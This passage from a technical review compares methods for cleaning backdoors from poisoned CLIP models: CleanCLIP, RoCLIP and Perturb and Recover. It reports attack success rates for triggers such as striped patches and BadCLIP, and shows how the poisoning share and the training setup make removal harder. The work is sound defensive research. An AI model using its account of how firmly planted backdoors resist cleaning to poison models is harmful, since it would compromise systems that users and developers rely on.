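The ASR falls steadily as the second estimate rises, but not as the first does. If the updates partly cancel out, doubling their number adds only about 40% to the distance the weights move, while doubling the learning rate doubles it. Five results are too few to establish a rule, and Singh and colleagues did not measure that distance.

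Each result also comes from a single run. Perturb and Recover's ASR had a standard deviation of 6.1 points against a striped patch. If CleanCLIP's ASR varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of almost 9 points, and the 16-point gap between the higher rate and the longer run could be partly due to chance. The drops of 27 and 46 points between the three learning rates are much harder to explain by chance.

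### Does moving the weights remove the backdoor by itself?

Singh and colleagues attribute backdoor removal to the learning rate rather than the self-supervised loss. They think a higher rate works because it moves the model's weights away from those of the poisoned model, and they conclude that CleanCLIP cleans effectively only "by destroying the original model".

The sweep is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because all five runs used the same loss. A direct test, which Singh and colleagues do not report, would repeat the run at 0.00003 with the contrastive loss alone. If the model again ended near 50% accuracy and 17% ASR, the self-supervised loss would be unnecessary against this trigger.

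Some of the results in the previous section are hard to explain only by how far the weights moved. With the reference settings, the models with a noise patch and a striped patch both ended at 53.0% accuracy, so their weights had probably moved about equally far, yet the striped patch kept a far higher ASR. Adding stripes to the distortions also removed the striped overlay without any change in learning rate, so the content of the self-supervised loss can matter a great deal.

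A second comparison keeps the schedule and changes the loss. Perturb and Recover uses a loss that directly rewards distance from the poisoned model's embeddings. Singh and colleagues normally run it with a learning-rate schedule of its own, but they also tried it with CleanCLIP's schedule and a peak rate of 0.00002:

| Trigger | CleanCLIP's loss | Perturb and Recover's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 53.0% accuracy, 62.3% ASR | 53.1% accuracy, 51.5% ASR |
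| Striped overlay | 53.1% accuracy, 61.8% ASR | 55.1% accuracy, 25.4% ASR |

The difference for the striped patch is small enough to be due to chance. For the overlay, ASR was 36 points lower and accuracy two points higher with the second loss, which is too large a difference to attribute to the learning rate.

A weaker version of their explanation fits the evidence better. The learning rate limits how far cleaning can move the model's weights, while the loss function influences the direction, and some directions remove more of the backdoor for the same drop in accuracy. "Destroying" is also a strong word for the run at a learning rate of 0.00003, which kept 86% of the poisoned model's accuracy.

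### The same settings on other backdoors

A defender can't tune the learning rate on the actual backdoor, so it matters whether settings found on one backdoor work on another. Singh and colleagues tested this by planting the striped patch in the same ResNet-50 model with three different target labels and cleaning each copy with the same reference settings. The ASR fell to 62.3% for "banana", 37.7% for "refrigerator" and 72.9% for "strawberry", while accuracy ended between 53.0% and 53.6%. The choice of target label apparently changed the final ASR by up to 35 points, though each result is from one run.

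The settings did worse on ViT-L/14, a much larger version of OpenAI's CLIP that developers often build into vision-language models. Because this model needs more memory, Singh and colleagues reduced the batch size to 120 pairs, then cut the run to three epochs to keep the number of updates similar. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 68.7%, a drop similar to the ResNet-50 model's, but the striped patch still worked on 84.5% of images. The model's size may be why the backdoor survived, but they had also planted it more heavily, with 1% of the data poisoned instead of 0.5% and eight epochs of training instead of five.

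The reference settings did much better than expected against BadCLIP, an attack with an optimised trigger. Liang, Zhu and colleagues, who designed BadCLIP, had tuned CleanCLIP themselves and reported 54.0% accuracy and 89.6% ASR after cleaning. Singh and colleagues cleaned the same poisoned model, taking it from 58.6% accuracy and 98.8% ASR to 53.8% accuracy and 40.1% ASR. They had chosen their settings on the striped patch, without using BadCLIP's ASR.

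Different settings more than halved the remaining ASR while lowering accuracy by 0.2 points. BadCLIP still succeeds on four out of ten images after CleanCLIP, but much of its apparent resistance came from how its designers had configured the defence. The comparison between CleanCLIP and Perturb and Recover calls for the same caution, because Singh and colleagues tried five combinations of settings for CleanCLIP and a wider search could have found a better one.

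They also tuned RoCLIP, a method for training CLIP from scratch on data that may contain poisoned pairs. RoCLIP alternates ordinary contrastive training with steps that match distorted images to captions from a changing pool. Singh and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuning and ran it on the ResNet-50 model for 24 epochs. Three runs involved the striped patch:

| Learning rate | Ordinary steps per pool step | Clean accuracy | ASR |
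|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 3 | 48.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.000005 | 2 | 47.9% | 83.2% |
| 0.00002 | 3 | 40.7% | 45.0% |

Using the pool more often changed almost nothing. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered ASR by 37 points and accuracy by 7.5 points, or about 5 points of ASR for each point of accuracy. At rates below 0.000005, ASR stayed at about 85%. RoCLIP's learning rate therefore controls the same kind of trade-off as CleanCLIP's, but RoCLIP loses more accuracy for each point of ASR removed. This may be partly because RoCLIP is meant for poisoned data, so Singh and colleagues left 2,000 poisoned pairs among its 400,000 training pairs. The model could keep relearning the backdoor from those pairs, whereas CleanCLIP used only trusted pairs.

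### How firmly the attacker planted the backdoor

An older result seems to show that far gentler cleaning is enough. Bansal and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP with a noise patch and cleaned it at a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of CleanCLIP's default. The ASR fell from 94.6% to 17%, and the cleaning cost only 1.4 points of accuracy. But they had also planted the backdoor at 0.000001. The noise-patch experiment by Singh and colleagues is the closest comparison, since both groups used the same kind of trigger, the same version of CLIP and 250,000 trusted pairs:

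| | Bansal and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for planting | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Poisoned pairs | 1,500 of 500,000 | 2,000 of 400,000 |
| Learning rate for cleaning | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| Before cleaning | 58.4% accuracy, 94.6% ASR | 57.5% accuracy, 99.2% ASR |
| After cleaning | 57% accuracy, 17% ASR | 53.0% accuracy, 14.5% ASR |

A backdoor planted with small updates may need only small updates to remove, because the poisoned weights have not moved far from OpenAI's original ones. The two experiments fit this idea but don't test it in isolation. If Bansal and colleagues kept their default of ten epochs in batches of 64, their cleaning run made about 39,000 updates, eight times as many as the other run. Singh and colleagues also didn't try lower learning rates on the noise patch, so they may have used a higher rate than necessary.

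The learning rate used to plant a backdoor cannot fully explain how hard it is to remove, either. Bansal and colleagues trained their small CLIP model from scratch at a rate of 0.0005 for 64 epochs, with the poisoned pairs present throughout. By the reasoning above, that backdoor should have been very hard to remove. Yet CleanCLIP at 0.00001, a fiftieth of the training rate, reduced the noise patch's ASR to about 10%.

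There is better evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters. Singh and colleagues varied this number for the striped patch and kept the planting and cleaning settings fixed. CleanCLIP left an ASR of 62.3% when poisoned pairs made up 0.5% of the data, and about 40% when they made up 0.25%. Bansal and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. They trained three small models with 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs, and the ASRs after cleaning were 2.38%, 3.66% and 7.7%.

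Backdoors with similarly high ASRs before cleaning can need different amounts of cleaning. The ASR was already above 95% with 75 poisoned pairs in the small model, and 92% with a poisoned share of 0.05% in OpenAI's CLIP. An attacker who uploads a finished model chooses both the learning rate for planting the backdoor and the number of poisoned pairs, so a defender cannot assume that the backdoor was lightly planted. One experiment supports cleaning at a learning rate of 0.000001, but its backdoor was planted at an equally low rate. Cleaning at ten times that rate left the striped patch with an ASR of 89.1%.

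### When the data took the blame for lower accuracy

The learning rate may also help explain an older finding about trusted data. When Bansal and colleagues cleaned their small models with pairs from COCO or SBU Captions, average accuracy fell from 18.9% to 15.1%, which they attributed to a mismatch with the original training data. But they used a learning rate of 0.0005 in those runs, fifty times the default and as high as at the start of the original training. They had also raised λ to 8.

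The individual results suggest that the settings were the main cause of the accuracy loss. Across four triggers and two data sources, all eight cleaned models ended with between 14.9% and 15.4% accuracy. COCO consists of photographs described by paid annotators, and SBU Captions of photographs with the text their owners posted online. If the mismatch were the main cause, two such different sources would be unlikely to produce almost identical losses. The higher λ is a less likely cause, since the same weight barely lowered accuracy at the default learning rate.

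That still leaves the effect of the data unmeasured. Measuring it would require cleaning with the original collection at a learning rate of 0.0005, or with COCO at 0.00001, and Bansal and colleagues report neither run. They say the settings they used gave their best results, which suggests that they tried others. This experiment does not show that pairs from another source necessarily lower accuracy by four points.

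The ASRs, unlike the accuracies, depended strongly on the source:

| Trigger | ASR after cleaning with COCO | ASR after cleaning with SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 29.31% | 2.5% |
| Blended | 0% | 19.74% |
| WaNet | 3.79% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent | 5.96% | 0.04% |

With COCO, the noise patch still had an ASR of 29.31%, almost three times what CleanCLIP had left at the default learning rate with the original collection. A learning rate fifty times higher removed less of the backdoor and did more damage. This is further evidence that moving the weights far enough in any direction is not sufficient to remove a backdoor.

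Bansal and colleagues' fine-tuning with ImageNet labels has a similar gap. They used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times CleanCLIP's default. Without a run at the default rate, it is unclear how much of the method's success came from the labels rather than the higher learning rate.

### Learning rates in ordinary image classifiers

Experiments on ordinary image classifiers show that a higher rate does not always buy a lower ASR. In Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, the models sort small photographs into ten classes. Lin and colleagues' method first finds weights that seem to carry the backdoor and sets them to zero, then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. The averages over eight attacks were:

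| Learning rate for fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 91.34% | 97.29% |
| 0.0001 | 91.83% | 15.37% |
| 0.001 | 92.50% | 7.12% |
| 0.01 | 91.70% | 2.18% |
| 0.1 | 79.43% | 6.69% |

Raising the learning rate as far as 0.01 lowered the ASR with almost no loss of zero-shot accuracy. The highest rate was worse on both measures. Fine-tuning serves a different purpose here than in CleanCLIP. In four models that Lin and colleagues checked before the repair, zeroing the weights had already reduced the ASR to zero, and some of the backdoor returned during ordinary fine-tuning.

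Plain fine-tuning is closer to the CLIP experiments. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023) tested it at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on classifiers for the same ten classes. Fine-tuning removed most backdoors when at least 10% of the training images were poisoned, but usually failed at 5% or less. In those cases, higher learning rates helped only slightly against the Blended trigger and lowered accuracy too much.

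A smaller share of poisoned data made the backdoor easier to remove from CLIP but harder to remove from these classifiers. Min and colleagues found that with few poisoned images, the classifier's internal features for triggered images were mixed with those of the target class, but with many, they formed a separate group that fine-tuning could detach. The CLIP experiments used much smaller poisoned shares, mostly 0.5% or less, and a different loss, so the two findings need not conflict. But a rule about poisoning rates learned from classifiers may be reversed for CLIP.

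Min and colleagues reduced the attack success rate far more by changing which weights were trained. They reset the classifier's last layer to random weights, froze it and fine-tuned all the layers below it. Averaged over four attacks with 0.5% and 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 15.11% and accuracy was 91.81%, compared with 74.36% and 92.61% after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

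## Verma and colleagues' search over learning rates and stopping points

Verma and colleagues cleaned their poisoned models at 12 to about 70 learning rates and measured clean accuracy and ASR after every epoch. This search shows much more than five cleaning runs can about how well CleanCLIP works with the best possible settings. For some models, they found checkpoints with hardly any backdoor left and no loss of accuracy. For others, every checkpoint with a low ASR had lost between a sixth and almost half of its accuracy.

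Verma and colleagues released the study as a preprint in November 2023 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

### How the search worked

Verma and colleagues trained small CLIP models for 64 epochs on 3 or 6 million captioned web images. In 0.05% of the image-caption pairs, the image contained a noise patch and the caption named a banana. The researchers trained two versions of each model. The contrastive-only version used the contrastive loss alone, as OpenAI's CLIP did. The two-loss version used the contrastive loss plus a self-supervised loss, the same sum that CleanCLIP uses for cleaning. Some newer training methods add a self-supervised loss because it raises zero-shot accuracy.

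Each cleaning run used CleanCLIP at λ = 1 on 100,000 trusted pairs, for 20 epochs in batches of 128. That is about 15,600 updates, as many as in CleanCLIP's default run. The main text of the study mentions 8 to 14 learning rates, but the appendix lists more for most models:

| Poisoned model | Rates for the contrastive-only version | Rates for the two-loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 million pairs | 13, from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻³ | The same 13 |
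| Small, 6 million pairs | 12, from 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 23, from 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Small, 6 million pairs, label-consistent trigger | 44, from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 71, from 10⁻⁸ to 7 × 10⁻³ |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 69, from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 62, from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻³ |

The search covers learning rates far below and far above CleanCLIP's default of 10⁻⁵. For the last row, Verma and colleagues started from OpenAI's finished model and used the two kinds of loss only while planting the backdoor.

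They count a checkpoint as clean if its ASR is at most 5%, and they report the most accurate clean checkpoint. Writing S for the set of all checkpoints from a search and A for clean accuracy, the reported number is

$$A^*(S) = \max\,\{\,A(s) : s \in S,\ \text{ASR}(s) \le 5\%\,\}$$

S contains 460 checkpoints, one for each of 20 epochs at each of 23 learning rates. Adding checkpoints to S can raise A* but never lower it.

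### The best clean checkpoints

| Poisoned model | Version | Accuracy before cleaning | Best accuracy at an ASR of 5% or less | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 million pairs | Contrastive-only | 16.00% | 16.49% | +3% |
| | Two-loss | 17.04% | 14.16% | −17% |
| Small, 6 million pairs | Contrastive-only | 23.76% | 24.04% | +1% |
| | Two-loss | 23.86% | 13.05% | −45% |
| Small, 6 million pairs, label-consistent trigger | Contrastive-only | 22.96% | About 25% | +10% |
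| | Two-loss | 23.09% | About 19% | −16% |
| Small, 6 million pairs, vision transformer | Contrastive-only | – | – | −30% |
| | Two-loss | – | – | −41% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | Contrastive-only | 60.30% | About 50% | −17% |
| | Two-loss | 59.81% | About 40% | −33% |

The accuracies marked "about" follow from the relative changes that Verma and colleagues report. The vision transformer is the same type of image encoder as the one in ViT-B/32.

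Removing the backdoor did not reduce accuracy in three of the small models trained with only the contrastive loss. The vision transformer was trained the same way but lost 30% of its accuracy, so removal does not preserve accuracy in every small model.

OpenAI's CLIP lost about ten percentage points of zero-shot accuracy in the better of its two cases. Models lost far less in the noise-patch experiments by Bansal and colleagues (1.4 points) and Singh and colleagues (4.5 points), but neither group reduced the ASR to 5%. The three results would fit a trade-off curve that becomes steep at the lowest ASRs, although the groups also used different numbers of trusted pairs and planted their backdoors differently.

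Planting a backdoor at a low learning rate evidently doesn't guarantee that it can be removed with little loss of zero-shot accuracy if the attacker trains for long enough. Verma and colleagues planted theirs at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the rate that Bansal and colleagues used on the same kind of model, but they trained for 64 epochs on 6 million pairs, or about 1.5 million updates for the contrastive-only version.

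### Two models that look alike before cleaning

Before cleaning, the two small models trained on 6 million pairs performed almost identically. Their clean accuracies differed by 0.1 points, because Verma and colleagues chose a two-loss checkpoint that matched the other model, and their ASRs were 99.98% and 99.45%. The trigger and the number of poisoned pairs were also the same. But the whole trade-off curve differed between the two models, and the best clean checkpoint had 24.04% accuracy for one and 13.05% for the other.

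Even a defender who knew the attack success rate (ASR) before cleaning could not have used it to predict the loss of accuracy. In OpenAI's CLIP, the two-loss backdoor had an ASR of 90.24% and the contrastive-only backdoor had an ASR of 99.20%, but removing the two-loss backdoor reduced accuracy by twice as much.

Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss, but batch size could also have contributed. The two-loss models trained in batches of 128 and the contrastive-only models in batches of 256, so the two-loss models received twice as many updates. Which of these was responsible makes little difference to a defender, because someone who downloads a model may not know its training loss or batch size, and an attacker who uploads a poisoned model can lie about how it was trained.

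CleanCLIP may fail on two-loss models because it trains them with losses they have already learned to minimize. Verma and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a third loss during cleaning. They sorted the trusted images into 1,000 groups and trained the image encoder to predict each image's group. In one variant, they formed the groups by clustering the images' embeddings. In the other, a much stronger model called SigLIP assigned each image to an ImageNet class, which they regard as cheating but useful for finding the limit of the approach. Neither variant cleaned the model without a large drop in accuracy. They conclude that two-loss models have learned the backdoor itself more strongly. The test doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the cleaning still included CleanCLIP's original losses.

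Singh and colleagues left open whether moving the weights far enough removes a backdoor whatever the loss. Verma and colleagues' search also bears on this question, and against a noise patch the choice of loss mattered as well as the distance. They cleaned their small noise-patch models with the contrastive loss alone and with the self-supervised loss alone, again at several learning rates. Each loss lowered the ASR only with a significant drop in accuracy, while the two together cleaned the contrastive-only models without any drop.

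### What extra tuning bought

The two-loss model trained on 6 million pairs was the hardest case among the small models, and Verma and colleagues tried several ways to improve on its 45% loss:

| Change to the cleaning run | Settings tried | Accuracy lost at an ASR of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 learning rates | 45% |
| 100 epochs instead of 20 | 13 learning rates | About 24% |
| 200,000 trusted pairs instead of 100,000 | 14 learning rates | About 90% |
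| λ of 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 4 learning rates for each weight | No clear trend |
| Strong regularisation | 9 strengths, 8 learning rates, 3 losses | No successful cleaning |
| Shrink and perturb | 8 learning rates | No successful cleaning |

Verma and colleagues use "successful" to mean a low ASR without a significant drop in accuracy, and none of the changes achieved that. They describe the gains from tuning as slight, which understates the effect of the longer run. It cut the drop in accuracy almost in half, leaving the model with about 18% accuracy instead of 13%.

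The longer run needs five times the computation, but this is still small compared with the model's original training. Its 100 epochs on 100,000 pairs process 10 million pairs, compared with 384 million in the original training. A search over thirteen such runs processes 130 million pairs, about a third of the original training, and the defender still has to know which run to keep.

The result was much worse with twice the trusted data, more likely because of the learning rates tried than because of the extra data. The search with 200,000 pairs tried no rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, whereas the original search tried four. If the best setting lay in that gap, the search with more data missed it. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about the value of extra data, but it shows how much a reported best point depends on which settings the researchers tried.

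Raising λ had worked for Bansal and colleagues on models trained with only the contrastive loss and attacked with noise triggers. On the model trained with two losses, λ = 2, 4, 6 and 8 gave no consistent improvement over λ = 1. Verma and colleagues tried only four learning rates for each value of λ, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Strong regularisation adds a penalty that keeps the model's weights small. Verma and colleagues combined it with the contrastive loss, the self-supervised loss and the sum of the two. They tried 216 combinations in all.

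Shrink and perturb changes the model before cleaning starts. It multiplies every weight by a factor below 1 and adds random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, α for the shrinking factor and σ for the strength of the noise. The aim is to damage the backdoor by shrinking the weights and adding noise, then repair the rest of the model by fine-tuning. Verma and colleagues produced 75 altered copies of the model, discarded those with an ASR of 15% or more and cleaned the most accurate of the rest. The method failed even with this advantage over a real defender, who could not have filtered the copies by ASR.

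### The stopping problem

Verma and colleagues selected each best accuracy knowing the checkpoints' ASRs. A defender who has the same 460 checkpoints but not their ASRs can at best pick the same one. Any other choice gives a clean model with lower accuracy or a model that still has a working backdoor. The published figures are therefore upper bounds on what a defender could get from these runs. CleanCLIP itself can do better with a wider search, as it did in the 100-epoch runs.

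Choosing the most accurate checkpoint would be a particularly bad substitute because the search includes learning rates as low as 10⁻⁹. Rates that low probably leave the model almost unchanged, with its accuracy and its backdoor intact.

How much the missing ASR matters depends on the path a model takes during cleaning. Verma and colleagues traced this path by plotting accuracy against ASR after each epoch. For the contrastive-only model trained on 6 million pairs, the three runs they show, each at a different learning rate, all moved smoothly to high accuracy and low ASR and stayed there. Higher learning rates lowered the ASR further without reducing accuracy, and extra epochs changed little. A defender who kept the last checkpoint of a run with this model would probably do well.

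With the two-loss model, by contrast, the best clean checkpoint came from the middle of training in all three runs shown. The trajectories were erratic, and further training could both lower accuracy and raise the ASR. Higher learning rates tended to lower the ASR but could also reduce accuracy.

In an invented example, a run reaches 15% accuracy and 30% ASR after epoch 6, 13% and 4% after epoch 9, and 12% and 11% after epoch 20. Only the checkpoint from epoch 9 counts as clean. The defender sees only the accuracies, which don't show that epoch 9 is the place to stop. A defender who kept the last checkpoint would have a less accurate model than the one from epoch 9, with more of the backdoor left.

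Verma and colleagues do not explain why the ASR can rise again when the trusted pairs contain no triggers. Perhaps the high learning rate early in the run weakens the link between trigger and target without erasing it, and the link recovers as the rate declines. Lin and colleagues similarly saw part of the backdoor return while fine-tuning ordinary classifiers. But if the model were recovering, its accuracy should also rise, and it sometimes fell in the runs where the ASR rose again.

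Because the learning rate declines over the whole run, stopping a 20-epoch run after epoch 10 gives a different model from completing a 10-epoch run. A defender who wanted to reuse a stopping epoch that had worked well for a similar model would also have to copy the learning-rate schedule and the total number of epochs.

### Training for as long as resources allow

Verma and colleagues advise cleaning contrastive-only models for as long as resources allow and keeping the final checkpoint. OpenAI trained CLIP with only the contrastive loss, and Singh and colleagues poisoned it with only that loss, so the advice should apply to their experiments. But when they ran CleanCLIP for ten epochs instead of five, the model lost another three points of accuracy.

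The longer run weakened the backdoor further but still left an ASR of 33%. These were two separate runs against a striped patch, each with its own schedule, so they don't show what would have happened after twenty or fifty epochs.

Verma and colleagues' own results give a stronger reason to doubt the advice. Their trajectories come from the small models trained on 6 million pairs. When they cleaned OpenAI's CLIP after contrastive-only poisoning, they tried 69 learning rates over 20 epochs, which gave 1,380 checkpoints. The best checkpoint with an ASR of at most 5% had lost 17% of its accuracy, so no run in that search can have ended with a low ASR and its accuracy intact. For the contrastive-only vision transformer, the loss was 30%. The advice is therefore well supported only for small models like those that produced the trajectories.

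Verma and colleagues also recommend that developers train new models with the contrastive loss alone, accepting slightly lower accuracy so that any backdoor is easier to remove later. In every pair of models in their table, the contrastive-only version lost less accuracy when cleaned. This advice may help someone about to train a model, but a defender who has already downloaded one can't change how it was trained.

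### Five poisoned pairs in the cleaning set

So far the trusted pairs have contained no poisoned ones. Verma and colleagues also mixed 5 or 10 poisoned pairs into the 100,000, which is a tenth or a fifth of the poisoned share in the original training data. Five were enough to do serious harm:

| Poisoned model | Best result with five poisoned pairs |
|---|---|
| Contrastive-only | Accuracy intact, but an ASR of about 30% to 50% |
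| Two-loss, 6 million pairs | ASR of 5% or less only after losing about 80% of accuracy |
| Two-loss, 3 million pairs | No checkpoint with an ASR below 90% |

Very few poisoned examples were enough to preserve the model's link between trigger and target. The cleaning data contained 5 poisoned pairs, which over 20 epochs gave 100 exposures in total. The original training on 6 million pairs included 3,000 poisoned pairs and gave 192,000 exposures in total. Longer cleaning would repeat the 5 pairs more often, which is another reason for caution about training as long as possible.

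The result for 3 million pairs is probably too pessimistic. That test used learning rates no higher than 3 × 10⁻⁵, while the search with purely trusted data went up to 4 × 10⁻³, so some of the failure may come from rates that were too low. This is less of a concern for the test on 6 million pairs, which included rates up to 7 × 10⁻⁴.

Perturb and Recover, a different cleaning method, may tolerate contamination better. Singh and colleagues used it to clean OpenAI's CLIP with 50 poisoned images among 250,000 cleaning pairs, four times the share in the five-pair test. The ASR of the striped overlay fell from 95.6% to 10.7%, with accuracy at 50.8%. With no poisoned images in the set, cleaning left an ASR of 0.1% and an accuracy of 53.5%, so the contamination still made both results worse. Singh and colleagues used a different trigger and model from Verma and colleagues, and nobody has compared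 the two methods on the same contaminated data.

A defender should therefore check any trusted pairs taken from the model's training data. A random sample of 100,000 from Verma and colleagues' 6 million pairs would contain about 50 poisoned ones, ten times as many as in the five-pair test. Bansal and colleagues' lightest attack poisoned only 75 of 3 million pairs, but a sample of the same size would still contain 2.5 poisoned pairs on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none.

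## Perturb and Recover: setting the distance from the poisoned model directly

With CleanCLIP, a defender controls how far the model moves only indirectly, through the learning rate and the length of the run. Perturb and Recover, by Singh and colleagues, makes that distance part of the loss. It forces the cleaned model's embeddings a set distance away from the poisoned model's, while ordinary contrastive training repairs the damage. At about the same accuracy as CleanCLIP, it left a lower ASR on almost every backdoor they tested, but only three of the eight backdoors in their ResNet-50 models ended at an ASR of 5% or less.

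### The push and the recovery

The method starts with two copies of the poisoned model. One stays frozen and the other trains on the trusted pairs. Each batch of N pairs goes through both copies, which gives the average squared distance between old and new embeddings, separately for images and captions:

$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert u_j - u_j^{P}\rVert^2, \qquad S_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert v_j - v_j^{P}\rVert^2$$

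Here u_j and v_j are the embeddings from the copy in training, and the superscript P marks those from the frozen copy. All embeddings have length one, so both distances lie between 0 and 4. The method subtracts them from the contrastive loss, which means that training increases them, but only up to the distance threshold τ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{image}} \le \tau]\; S_{\text{image}} + \mathbb{1}[S_{\text{text}} \le \tau]\; S_{\text{text}}\Big)$$

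The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 while the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The push on the images therefore stops once the image distance passes τ, and the push on the captions stops once the caption distance does. After both stop, only the contrastive loss remains. If later updates bring the embeddings back within τ, the push resumes, which Singh and colleagues observed for occasional batches.

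The formula also determines when the push is strongest. If θ is the angle between an old and a new embedding, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, and its slope is 2 sin θ. The slope is zero when the embeddings are identical and largest when they are at a right angle. The first updates therefore come almost entirely from the contrastive loss. The push grows as the model moves away from the poisoned one, and with the usual τ it is close to full strength when it switches off.

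Singh and colleagues tracked a run on the model with the watermark-text trigger. The contrastive loss rose quickly at first, then fell once the distance reached the threshold. The ASR dropped while the distance grew and kept dropping during the recovery. Stopping at the end of this run would have been sensible, unlike in Verma and colleagues' runs on two-loss models, where the ASR could rise again late in training.

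The default run takes ten epochs over 250,000 pairs in batches of 2,048, or about 1,220 updates. The learning rate starts at 0.00003, falls linearly to 0.000003 over five epochs, and then declines almost to zero. Each training image has a 50% chance of getting mild random noise and a 50% chance of getting CutOut, which blanks out a patch covering 0.5% to 1% of the image.

Perturb and Recover needs about 1.5 times as much computation per pair as ordinary contrastive training, because each pair also passes through the frozen copy. CleanCLIP needs the same amount per pair, because it also processes altered copies. But CleanCLIP ran for five epochs in these comparisons, so a full run of Perturb and Recover used about twice as much computation as a full run of CleanCLIP.

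### What a threshold of 2.15 means

Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15 in all their main experiments. For embeddings of length one,

$$\lVert u - u^{P}\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{2.15}{2} = -0.075$$

An average cosine of −0.075 corresponds to an angle of about 94 degrees, so by this measure a picture's new embedding no longer resembles its old one.

This has a practical consequence, inferred here from the formula because Singh and colleagues do not discuss it. An image search service usually computes the embeddings of its pictures once and stores them. After cleaning, the embedding of a new query would no longer be comparable with the stored ones, so the owner would have to recompute them all with the cleaned model. A classifier trained on the old image embeddings would probably need retraining too. Zero-shot classification avoids this problem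 as long as the owner also recomputes the embeddings of the class captions.

A large distance does not by itself remove a backdoor. Suppose an owner multiplied every image embedding and every caption embedding by −1:

$$\lVert -u_j - u_j\rVert^2 = 4, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \langle -u_j, -v_k\rangle = \langle u_j, v_k\rangle$$

The last step in each of CLIP's encoders is a linear layer. Flipping the signs of the parameters in both layers would make the distance from the poisoned model as large as possible, but it would not change the similarity between any image and caption. Clean accuracy and ASR would therefore stay the same.

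Singh and colleagues assume that a large enough perturbation destroys the link between trigger and target. Their training curves suggest why this often works. The contrastive loss rose sharply during the perturbation, whereas it would have stayed flat if both encoders had only rotated together. The perturbation evidently broke many of the links between images and captions, and the trusted pairs then did not train the model to rebuild the one between the trigger and "banana". However, τ measures only how far ordinary images and captions have moved, and the loss places no requirement on triggered images, which never appear in the batches.

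### Choosing τ on one model

Singh and colleagues tried several values of τ on one model, the ResNet-50 version of OpenAI's CLIP with the striped patch. They picked 2.15 because it roughly matched CleanCLIP's 53.0% accuracy on that model. They then used 2.15 for the other triggers and for two larger versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. They also designed the learning-rate schedule on the striped-patch model.

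A defender could choose τ in the same way, because matching a target accuracy does not require knowing the ASR. Choosing the target is harder, because the researchers took theirs from a CleanCLIP run that they had selected partly for its ASR.

Because of this choice, the result for the striped patch is only one point on the method's trade-off curve. In the same sweep, larger values of τ removed that backdoor completely, with what Singh and colleagues describe as a small loss of accuracy. CleanCLIP did not remove it completely at any loss weight λ.

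### Results at equal accuracy

Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR after cleaning, in percent:

| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, Perturb and Recover | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, Perturb and Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 53.0 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 6.3 | 55.1 / 6.4 | 55.5 / 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 53.0 / 62.3 | 53.0 / 42.4 | 54.7 / 86.8 | 54.4 / 50.1 |
| Noise overlay | 53.4 / 19.5 | 53.6 / 0.0 | 55.0 / 0.1 | 55.5 / 0.0 |
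| Striped overlay | 53.1 / 61.8 | 53.5 / 0.1 | 55.0 / 15.2 | 54.6 / 0.1 |
| Triangle overlay | 52.9 / 48.7 | 52.9 / 10.3 | 54.6 / 91.4 | 54.9 / 15.9 |
| Watermark text | 53.3 / 42.4 | 53.4 / 18.1 | 54.7 / 62.9 | 56.1 / 37.3 |
| WaNet | 52.9 / 0.0 | 54.4 / 0.0 | – | – |
| BadCLIP | 53.8 / 40.1 | 53.4 / 30.4 | 55.2 / 19.6 | 54.7 / 18.2 |

Across the eight ResNet-50 models, the attack success rate averaged 13% after Perturb and Recover and 36% after CleanCLIP. The accuracies are close enough for a fair comparison of these results, but the difference can't be attributed to the loss functions alone because the runs also differed in schedule, length, batch size and distortions.

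The advantage was largest for the striped overlay and the triangles, and close to zero for BadCLIP on ViT-B/32. It also depended on the target label. With the striped patch, Perturb and Recover left an ASR of 42.4% when the target was "banana", 34.4% for "refrigerator" and 28.8% for "strawberry". CleanCLIP's ASR was three points higher for "refrigerator" and 44 points higher for "strawberry".

Singh and colleagues repeated three of the ResNet-50 runs, and the table shows the averages over three runs for those cases:

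| Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Striped overlay | 53.5% ± 0.2 | 0.1% ± 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 53.0% ± 0.6 | 42.4% ± 6.1 |
| BadCLIP | 53.4% ± 0.4 | 30.4% ± 3.1 |

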